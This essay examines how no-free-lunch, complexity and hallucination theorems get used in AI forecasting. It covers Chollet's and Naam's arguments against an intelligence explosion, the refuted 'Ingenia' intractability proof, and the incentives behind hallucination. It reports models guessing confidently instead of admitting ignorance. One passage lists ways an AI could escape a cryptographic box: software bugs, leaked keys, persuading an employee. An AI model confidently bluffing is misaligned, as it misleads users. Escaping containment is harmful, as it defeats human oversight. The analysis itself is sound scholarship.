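The Persister wins in that world because of its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others. Whether one learner can do well on many problems depends on whether the same bias works for all of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that to a surprising extent it does, because real data are much simpler than random data.

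Kolmogorov complexity measures the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while the shortest program for a typical random string is about as long as the string itself. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. Almost all the datasets in a uniform average are therefore ones that nobody could compress or learn from. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets and found the labels far too compressible to be random.

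They also found that neural networks favor simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. When they rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images, a small vision network still learned to predict well from them. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that come from short formulas, and larger versions did so more strongly. Even untrained language models, with random weights, gave higher probability to simple, repetitive sequences.

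People assemble datasets where they already expect to find a pattern, so these are not a fair sample of the world, but forecasts are mostly about tasks that people choose for similar reasons. A more serious problem is that compressible data can still be hard to learn. For example, a short program can produce encrypted text that looks random to anyone without the key. The evidence from real datasets is strong enough to set aside the uniform average, but it doesn't show that every useful pattern can feasibly be learned. The Ingenia theorem, a claimed proof that creating human-like AI by learning is intractable, depends on a similar question about which data sources to allow.

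### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass us. Chollet argued, among other things, that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that the no-free-lunch theorem proves this in the abstract. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that people are specialized in the problem of being human.

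Mind Matters (2018), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, repeated the argument. A reader on the forum page *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* wrote that they had once hoped someone would find a perfect optimization algorithm, but had now learned that this was impossible and that there was no general intelligence. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, reports that some people use the theorems to dismiss worries about AGI.

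The forum reader was right that no algorithm is best for every possible problem. But under the no-free-lunch theorem, everything performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems, including people, octopuses and coin flips. If that prevented machines from far surpassing people in the real world, it would also have prevented people from far surpassing octopuses. Aaronson objected at the time that the theorem is a trivial statement about random instances and that citing it to show the limits of AI was a bad sign.

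In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares ways of predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2). It does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person can do better still by spotting a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the flips are heads. By the no free lunch theorem, none of these predictors beats the others on average over all possible sequences. In a world with patterns, though, each is more general than the one before, and the theorem doesn't rule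 out a predictor more general than people.

Chollet's conclusion also wouldn't rule out the process he wanted to rule out, even if we granted it. AI research is a specific problem, and a machine that was superhuman only at AI research could still start that process. To rule it out with the theorem, he would need to show that people already exploit nearly all the useful structure in problems like AI research, which is an empirical claim that no-free-lunch theorems can't support. His other arguments, such as that intelligence depends on its environment and the surrounding culture, need their own evidence. So does his observation that the AI systems of 2017 were extremely specialized, which was fair then but is much less true of models that now write software and help prove theorems.

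### When the assumptions fail

The no-free-lunch theorems show that data alone can't make a learner successful. Any learner that beats chance relies on assumptions that happen to fit its world, and those assumptions may stop fitting if the world changes. Laplace's rule, for example, assumes that a coin's bias stays the same. Suppose the rule has recorded 72 heads and 26 tails, so it gives heads a 73 percent chance. Someone then swaps the coin for one that lands heads only 7 percent of the time. After another thousand flips, the rule will typically still give heads about 13 percent, because it counts the old flips as heavily as the new ones. A rule that gave recent flips more weight would adapt sooner, but it would be less accurate while the coin stayed the same. Which rule is better depends on how often the coin is swapped, and no learner can determine this without a further assumption.

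## Worst-case hardness and the claimed proof that AGI is intractable

An NP-hardness theorem is about the hardest instances of a problem, however rare they are, but people usually need good answers to the instances they have. Writers have nevertheless argued from such theorems that AI can't improve itself at a runaway pace, that hard problems will limit even a superintelligence, and that nobody can build AGI by machine learning. The last claim appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2024 as a mathematical proof.

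### The traveling salesman

The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. For 30 cities there are 29 × 28 × … × 1 ÷ 2 possible routes, or about 4.4 × 10³⁰, since the starting point and direction make no difference. A computer that checked a billion billion routes per second would need about 140,000 years to check them all.

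The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, is NP-hard. A computer doesn't have to check every route to solve it. A method from 1962 solves 20 cities in seconds and needs about a trillion steps for 30, which is still manageable. But the number of steps more than doubles with each added city, and 100 cities would take about 10³⁴ steps.

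Gwern reports in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that researchers have exactly solved instances of the traveling salesman problem with up to 85,900 cities, although worst-case hardness alone might lead a forecaster to expect even a thousand to be hopeless. For a "world tour" of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible by 2007. On a trip of 1,000 kilometers, that would be a detour of at most 474 meters. They can calculate this margin without knowing the shortest route because their programs also compute a length that no route can beat. A route of exactly that length is optimal.

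These programs are not guaranteed to finish quickly on every map. The 85,900-city solution is still exact, while the world tour gives up a tiny amount of accuracy as well. In 2013 Marek Karpinski, Michael Lampis and Richard Schmied showed that even guaranteeing a route within about 0.8 percent of the shortest is NP-hard when the only restriction on the distances is that a detour is never shorter than the direct trip. The world tour is about 17 times closer to optimal than that. This does not contradict their theorem, which is also about the worst tables of distances, because places on a globe have much more structure than the theorem assumes.

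### Go and protein folding

The formal problem for the board game Go is to decide, for any position on an *n*-by-*n* board, which player can force a win. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that this takes exponential time in the worst case under one common set of rules. His proof doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture, so the result is more secure than the hardness of the traveling salesman problem.

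People play Go on a 19-by-19 board, and a theorem about how difficulty grows with board size doesn't apply to a single size. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo also had an easier goal than the formal problem, because it only had to choose better moves than its opponent. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Perfect play is a separate standard from superhuman play. Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, calls AlphaGo and its successors superhuman while testing strong programs against perfect play in endgames. Human professionals are far from perfect too, losing about 1.2 percentage points of win probability per move according to one analysis that Gwern cites.

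Superhuman programs can still fail badly. *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* reports that people found Go positions where such an AI loses but a relative newcomer would win. Average performance in ordinary games wouldn't reveal this weakness, so worst-case performance matters more when an opponent can search for the worst case. But Robson's theorem doesn't explain the weakness, since novices can handle the same positions.

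Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always challenge computers, so people who push forward the boundary of hard problems need not fear running out of work. In the same passage, he named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes. Gwern points out that those games are computationally hard in the same sense that Myhrvold thought would protect mathematicians. The mathematical results of 2026 have since weakened his argument about mathematics itself.

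Protein folding is the process by which a chain of amino acids takes on its three-dimensional shape. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that a simplified version of the problem is NP-hard. In their model, each link of the chain either repels water or doesn't, and sits on a point of a cubic grid. The task is to find, for any possible chain, the fold that brings the most water-repelling links next to one another.

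DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the final shape of natural proteins from roughly 170,000 known structures and from patterns among related proteins, without solving that problem or simulating the physics of folding. In a 2020 contest on unpublished structures, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a meter, less than the width of a carbon atom. Natural proteins are also an unusual sample of all possible chains. A chain that took astronomically long to find its best shape would be of little use to a cell, so evolution would tend to favor chains that fold reliably.

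### Naam's argument against runaway self-improvement

The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam applied this kind of reasoning to the intelligence explosion in two guest posts on Charles Stross's blog in early 2014, and Gwern quotes the posts at length. Naam argued that most interesting real-world problems get disproportionately harder as they grow. Computational chemistry, for example, is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s.

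How much this matters depends on how steeply the work grows. If the work rises with the square of the number of atoms, a trillion times more computing power can handle a molecule a million times larger, but if it doubles with each atom, the same increase adds only about 40 atoms. Naam thought designing minds might be a problem of either sort. He wrote that even if the difficulty rises only with the square of the target intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only an AI 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

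Naam's 70 percent figure is wrong on his own assumptions. If a human team of intelligence 1 has built an AI of intelligence 2, the square rule gives that AI a design difficulty of 4. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team, so it can manage a difficulty of 8. The square root of 8 is about 2.8, so the new AI is 141 percent as intelligent as its designer. Naam gets 70 percent by dividing by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying. Gwern makes the simpler objection that an AI could always copy itself and get a successor that is 100 percent as intelligent.

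The corrected calculation still doesn't produce a runaway. Its results, in the middle column below, approach 4 and never pass it. In the second post, Naam reported that a reader had graphed many such cases and that almost any nonlinear difficulty led to this kind of leveling off. He noted that the graphs left out hardware improvements over time. The last column shows the results under the same square rule if each designer has twice the computing power of the one before, assuming that twice the power means twice the design work.

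| System | Intelligence, same computing power each time | Intelligence, computing power doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.8 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.4 | 8 |
| Fourth AI | 3.7 | 16 |

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that each AI starts from scratch. Suppose instead that research accumulates, so that reaching intelligence *I* takes *I*² units of research in total, and an AI of intelligence *I* does *I* units a year. Intelligence then rises by half a unit every year, without limit, even on fixed hardware. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so this growth is not an explosion.

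Naam asked a good question, but it is about research productivity, and complexity theory can't answer it. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes a newer version that puts it directly. If the returns to software research are above a certain threshold, AI systems improving their own software produce faster and faster doublings, even with a fixed stock of chips. Below the threshold, the doublings slow down and the process fizzles out. The returns have to be estimated from data on how much research each past improvement took, not from an NP-hardness proof, and a shortage of good training data could lower them. Naam listed problems that are exponentially hard, including the traveling salesman, and said it was not at all unlikely that boosting intelligence would turn out to be one of them, but he never claimed to have proved it.

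Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied to Naam's posts soon after they appeared. He compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely. That seems a fair description of the argument at the time, and it counts against confident predictions on both sides.

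Self-improvement might have serious consequences even if it fizzles out. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover even cases where the gains quickly fizzle out or only multiply the speed of progress. It warns that self-improvement could be extremely dangerous, in part because AI capabilities might advance faster than research on making AI safe. Gwern similarly objects that the early writers on the singularity never required improvement to continue forever, and that stopping well above human ability would be enough.

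### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

Gwern reconstructs the general argument from complexity as a chain:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
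5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

If all five premises hold, even the most capable AI won't change much. But the argument needs all five, and Gwern considers each of them questionable or false.

Gwern disputes the first premise, arguing that the hardness proofs are about methods that are general, exact and reliable in the worst case. A program can settle for an answer that is very probably right, or use known features of its inputs. People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. The traveling salesman results show how much such concessions can help, and they also undermine the second premise.

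Gwern's reply to the third premise is that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs a thousand times faster because of better code, specialized chips or more machines. This is true, but it helps less than Gwern suggests when growth is exponential. If the work doubles with each added item, an agent with a thousand times the computing power can handle only about ten more items. Constant factors matter more when difficulty grows more slowly. If the work grows as the square of the problem's size, the same advantage allows a problem about 32 times larger.

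The objections to the last two premises are stronger, because they would apply even if every task were exponentially hard. Small differences in performance can decide who wins. A runner can win a gold medal by a fraction of a second, and because margins in shipping are thin, a company gains a great deal by cutting the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes. Advantages also accumulate over repeated contests. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the program Komodo, as of 2016, should score about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game had a winner, Komodo would then win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

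Gwern points out that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as capable, so the returns to extra neurons were apparently diminishing long before humans appeared. Humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as cats, still took over the planet. Diminishing returns can therefore go together with enormous consequences, though the comparison doesn't show that another increase would have similar effects.

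Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that P ≠ NP, if true, limits all classical digital computation and plausibly human brains as well, so it doesn't distinguish people from machines. To defeat humanity, he wrote, robots would only need imperfect heuristics better than the ones evolution gave us, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. He added that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

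Forecasts usually compare an AI with people or with last year's AI, and a limit that applies to both can't determine which is ahead. His point is easy to miss because people tend to compare an AI with an ideal problem-solver, and the theorem does show a gap between those two.

### Hard problems as a cage

Other writers find the same limits reassuring. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Pebblebed, Adams (2026) argues that fears of superintelligence depend on a word with no technical definition, whereas complexity theory has proven theorems about what any program can do. He proposes that anyone serious about confining AI should build the obstacles out of hard problems, as cryptographers do, to make "boxes that no intelligence can escape". Even if nobody does so, he expects natural hard problems to box in a superintelligence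 just as they box us in.

The argument from worst-case hardness is partly right that even a very clever AI can't do everything, and a scenario in which an AI instantly finds the best solution to any planning problem assumes something that is probably false. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far the other way when it states that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the limits of AI or human capabilities. The security of online banking, for example, depends on computations believed to be infeasible for everyone.

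But NP-hardness is a poor basis for concluding that AI can't do something, because an NP-hard problem may be easy on most instances. Encryption, for example, must be hard to break nearly every time, so cryptographers rely on stronger assumptions about typical instances, which P ≠ NP isn't known to imply.

A greater weakness is that an AI trying to get out doesn't have to solve the mathematical problem that the lock relies on. It might exploit a bug in the surrounding software, find an unprotected copy of the key, or persuade an employee to let it out. Human attackers already work this way. Gwern lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, including planting hardware in computers intercepted in the mail, introducing backdoors into software and obtaining private keys through subpoenas. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring large numbers is often among the least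 important influences on a system's security.

Aaronson's objection applies to the natural boxes. They confine people too, so they offer protection only if the AI needs to do something that is formally hard, not just hard for us. Adams doesn't show that acquiring money, influence or computing power is formally hard, and people acquire all three with imperfect methods. He acknowledges that he has no exact way to turn cryptography into AI safety. He also asks those who favor extreme measures against AI to support them with a formalism at least as rigorous as complexity theory. That is a reasonable request, but his own reassurance doesn't meet that standard either.

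### The Ingenia theorem

The arguments so far rely on hardness theorems about other problems. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove one about creating human-like AI itself. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train such an AI on data about human behavior. They give her perfect data and any learning method, present or future, so that a proof that she fails would apply even more strongly to real engineers.

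They call her task AI-by-Learning. Each situation is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and each behavior is a shorter or longer string of a fixed length. For every situation *s*, some set of behaviors B_*s*, out of the set B of all possible behaviors, counts as human-like. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many situation-behavior pairs as she likes from a distribution D. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

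Pr[A(*s*) is in B_*s*] ≥ |B_*s*|/|B| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. The margin only has to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/*n*^*d* for some constant *d* once *n* is large. Suppose the only behaviors are "yes" and "no", and one of them is human-like in each situation. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the program has to be right 50.01 percent of the time. Her method can fail to find such a program on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is also non-negligible.

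The proof is a reduction from an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of labeled examples, each a string of *n* bits with a one-bit answer, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard.

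Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the one-bit answers as behaviors, and run her method on the examples.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this enough times to make one success very likely, and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program beats a coin flip by a clear margin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

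If a perfect program exists, her method must eventually produce a program that does better than chance, and if no short program beats chance, nothing it produces can pass the test. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, with only a small chance of error. Most researchers believe this is impossible, though that is a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The conclusion is that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

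Van Rooij and colleagues concluded from this that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and wrote that they had formally proved it. They argued that any AI built within the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of a mind, and is at best a "decoy". They also thought the theorem explains why AI systems look human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones.

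The public statements were equally strong. ScienceBlog carried a release in which Olivia Guest said there will never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning, because we would run out of natural resources long before getting close. The release used as its comparison the way people in conversation draw on things they learned long ago. The Belgian trade site Computable repeated the statement in Dutch. The theorem describes how the required computation grows as *n* increases. It doesn't include an estimate of natural resources, the value of *n* for a conversation, or the computation required at that value.

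The paper makes the testable claim that AIs produced in practice necessarily fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than chance. In ordinary conversations, current models far exceed that standard. A language model's answer to a question is usually something a person would write, while a random string of letters almost never is. One could reply that models will fall below the standard in sufficiently complex situations, but the theorem doesn't specify when that happens.

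### Guerzhoy's refutation

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because it changes what D stands for. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behavior in different situations, but in the proof D is the distribution from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, restricted only in that a program must be able to generate samples from it in polynomial time.

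In the first step of the reduction, we give Dr. Ingenia's method a set of artificial examples, and the argument depends on the method learning from them if any method can. But a method that learns from human behavior doesn't have to learn from every source that a computer can generate. If it fails on the artificial examples, we get no solution to Perfect-vs-Chance and no contradiction, and the method may still work well on people.

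One could repair the logic by defining AI-by-Learning as the task of learning from any such source, and the paper's appendix does require a method that works "regardless of the distribution". The proof is then valid, but the problem is no longer specific to minds. The theorem means that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which, as Guerzhoy notes, researchers have known in general terms since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The requirement to handle any source also answers the claim that idealized conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's job easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring her to succeed with sources that no human resembles.

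Guerzhoy also shows the problem by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled with what they show. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "human-like behavior" with "correct label", every step of the proof reads as before, because no step uses any fact about people. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

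A defender could object that the network's success on ImageNet doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, because ImageNet has a fixed size and the theorem is about growth. Guerzhoy allows for a remote possibility that someone classified ImageNet despite its being intractable, and gives a second example that avoids this problem. The task is to label images of any size by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. A program can easily learn this rule however large the images get. Yet the same substitution would "prove" the task intractable, so the formal argument alone can't establish its conclusion about a particular source of data.

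The claimed proof treats a particular problem as intractable because the general problem is hard in the worst case. The same mistake would lead someone to conclude that every instance of the traveling salesman problem is intractable. Guerzhoy compares it to calling one logical formula intractable because satisfiability in general is NP-complete, without checking whether that formula is hard. Human behavior is a particular source of data with a great deal of structure. For example, the moves in a record of human chess games follow the rules of chess.

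### Can the proof be repaired?

According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and its first author, Iris van Rooij, have treated as significant the restriction to distributions that a program can sample efficiently. The restriction makes the theorem more interesting than no free lunch, which also counts sources with no pattern. In the first case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a short program explains the data perfectly, yet finding anything better than chance can still be infeasible. But the restriction is far too loose, because it allows "behavior" that a cryptographic scrambling function produces and strings that nobody would ever say. Showing that human behavior is nearly this varied would be a remarkable discovery, and van Rooij and colleagues don't attempt it.

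Another possible repair is to find a part of human behavior that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, so perhaps the data include the inputs and outputs of arbitrary programs. Guerzhoy doubts this works. Working memory is limited, so people usually need pen and paper for a long algorithm. If the data include their written steps, learning may become much easier. Leaving the steps out could make the task impossible but also uninteresting, like predicting coded messages without the secret key. People may also mostly follow known algorithms, whose code a learner can find in its training data.

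Any repair would also have to deal with inductive bias. A method suited to human behavior might succeed where a blind search fails, as image-recognition networks did with photographs. Nobody has proved that a suitable bias for AGI exists or that engineers will find it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. Their paper argues that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a tractable procedure that is guaranteed to find it. That may be a fair reply to the word "inevitable", but a forecaster who gives AGI a 30 or 70 percent chance by some date doesn't need a proof of inevitability or a guaranteed procedure.

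van Rooij and colleagues published their theorem in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, lists his refutation as appearing in the same journal in 2026, with "intractable" in place of "impossible" in the title. He gives the theorem's authors credit for stating their argument formally, since that is what allowed him to locate the error. He also finds that a surprising number of skeptical arguments about language models, when stated precisely, come down to the same claim that human-level language can't be learned from a feasible amount of data.

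The newer paper also argues from our own existence. If a physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language, and producing such creatures is computationally intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy takes this as a reason not to assume P ≠ NP without argument when discussing what machines can do. A simpler explanation is that producing such creatures is tractable. The argument from our existence counts against the broad claim in the 2024 abstract, that *creating* human-like cognition is intractable. It is weaker against the narrower claim about learning from records of behavior, because evolution had billions of years and got its feedback from survival rather than from a dataset.

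## Unavoidable errors: hallucination theorems and compounding mistakes

Theorems about hallucination usually require perfection, whereas the Ingenia theorem required results barely better than random guessing. They prove that a language model will sometimes present a falsehood as fact, but a forecaster needs to know how often, since a model that is wrong once in a billion answers can still be useful and one that is wrong in half of them is not. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a more ambitious argument, that a small chance of error at each word makes failure almost certain in any long answer.

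### A truth built to disagree with the models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world where every question has exactly one correct answer, which some program can compute. A model hallucinates, by their definition, if at every stage of its training it gets at least one question wrong. Their proof uses the same do-the-opposite trick as the halting proof:

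1. List all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry.
2. List all the questions.
3. Let the correct answer to the first question be anything except what the first model answers, the correct answer to the second be anything except what the second model answers, and so on.

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many. If the correct answer to question 5 differs from the answers of the first five models, and likewise for every other question, then model 5 is wrong about question 5 and every later question. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, which covers all existing models.

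The proof defines the "truth" to differ from the models' answers, but whether a shark is a mammal doesn't depend on what any model answers. The theorem shows that each model would get some *possible* set of truths wrong, and we need a further argument to show that it would get the actual truths wrong. Xu and colleagues offer some real examples, such as the exponentially long lists of strings that Sikka and Sikka also use, but a model can decline to write out such a list without saying anything false.

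They also concede that the theorem doesn't apply to a system that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or a calculator, and that it gives little insight into probabilities. Much of the public discussion left out these major concessions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, mention an online encyclopedia and a journalist's article that treated such theorems as fundamental limits of language models.

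### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal theorem and prove a slightly stronger version of it. But they object that an infinite set of questions can still have almost no chance of coming up. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes errors on infinitely many questions, but users will see an error less than once in a million tries.

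A suitable training method can provably push the probability of error as low as we like, whatever the correct answers are, if it gets enough training data. The data must contain only acceptable answers, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as users' questions. The method in the proof memorizes the examples and returns a blank for any other question. This works because enough examples will cover nearly every short question, and very long questions are rare.

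This theorem is no better as a forecast than the one it answers. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ 20-character strings of letters and spaces, so a memorizer could need more examples than anyone will ever collect, and Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about language. But they do establish that if a model's errors are frequent enough to matter, the cause is its data or its training method, and the diagonal argument doesn't explain them.

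Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang's *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) draws the same distinction in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, where a learner sees examples and has to generate new valid strings. A generator that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but it makes only 1,000 in its first million steps, and its error rate shrinks toward zero. For any rate above zero, the paper constructs a collection of languages that forces every generator to err at least that often. These collections are all too large to fit in even an infinite list, so they don't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result.

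### Facts that appear only once

One hallucination theorem, which concerns calibrated models, does give a frequency. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply the idea to statements. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text at that rate. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes models toward calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text. Developers call the resulting model a base model.

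The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody can work out from a rule. It relies on a method of Turing's for estimating the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the observations in a sample are of things that appear only once, that chance is about a fifth.

For example, suppose the training data include 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we ask the model about people drawn from the same source, about 20 percent of them will be missing from the training data. The model has no information about their birthdays, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A calibrated model that has learned to answer as its source does will therefore be wrong about 20 percent of the time.

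The exact bound is a little lower. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that subtracts about half a percentage point here for lucky guesses and 1.5 points for sampling error, leaving at least 18 percent, minus any miscalibration. The 2023 version would have subtracted 82 points instead of half a point, so it would have given no bound for birthdays. It was useful only for facts with thousands of plausible false versions for each true one. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the older bound also becomes uninformative once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

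This theorem is valuable because it predicts which facts models will get wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what for lunch contain a fact found nowhere else. If so, a calibrated model would make up facts in about half of the lunch posts it writes. But there is no statistical reason for a model to make up references to published articles, which usually appear many times, or to fail at arithmetic, which follows rules. Those errors must have another cause, which better training or a different design might fix.

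Kalai and Vempala's "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" warns readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Its result applies only to calibrated models. After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods, which can make them less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before this further training and noticeably less so afterward.

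### Why models bluff

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, though nothing in the theorems prevented it from answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also point out that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

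"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist because developers grade models like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Training models to score well on such tests therefore teaches them to guess.

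Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 3 points for *t* = 75 percent. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right should then answer, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. With a 60 percent chance, its expected score is −0.6, so it should abstain.

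Unlike the inevitability theorems, this argument about incentives implies that hallucination rates depend on what developers reward. If models hallucinate because developers reward confident guesses, rates should differ a lot between companies and change when a company changes what it rewards.

### What the measured rates count

Papers define "hallucination" differently, which matters when comparing rates. *Hallucination Stations* counts even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without doing the required computation. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) defines it as excess confidence. Karpowicz treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, competing to shape the answer. When they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can at once report their knowledge truthfully, add no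 unearned confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer. The excess confidence can accompany a correct answer, and Karpowicz says the result doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail, so forecasters can't derive an error rate from it.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a narrower definition. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), tests models on factual questions from many fields and penalizes wrong answers. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, so a rate of 59 percent doesn't mean 59 percent of all the model's answers are false.

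In the autumn of 2026, hallucination rates varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was even higher. The model answered 68 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, of 46, so it must have been wrong on 22 percent of the questions, or about 69 percent of those it didn't get right.

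Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it was right on about 59 percent of the questions and wrong on fewer than 5 percent. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude leads by 68 to 59. A one-point penalty puts Gemini ahead by 54 to 46, and the three-point penalty from the previous example widens its lead to about 45 to 2.

A capable model can also have a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on the firm's overall index that October. A month earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a tie between Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate on an older version of the test was 51 percent, down 41 points from the 92 percent that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for OpenAI's previous model. These gaps fit the incentive account much better than the diagonal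 theorem, which applies equally to all of these models.

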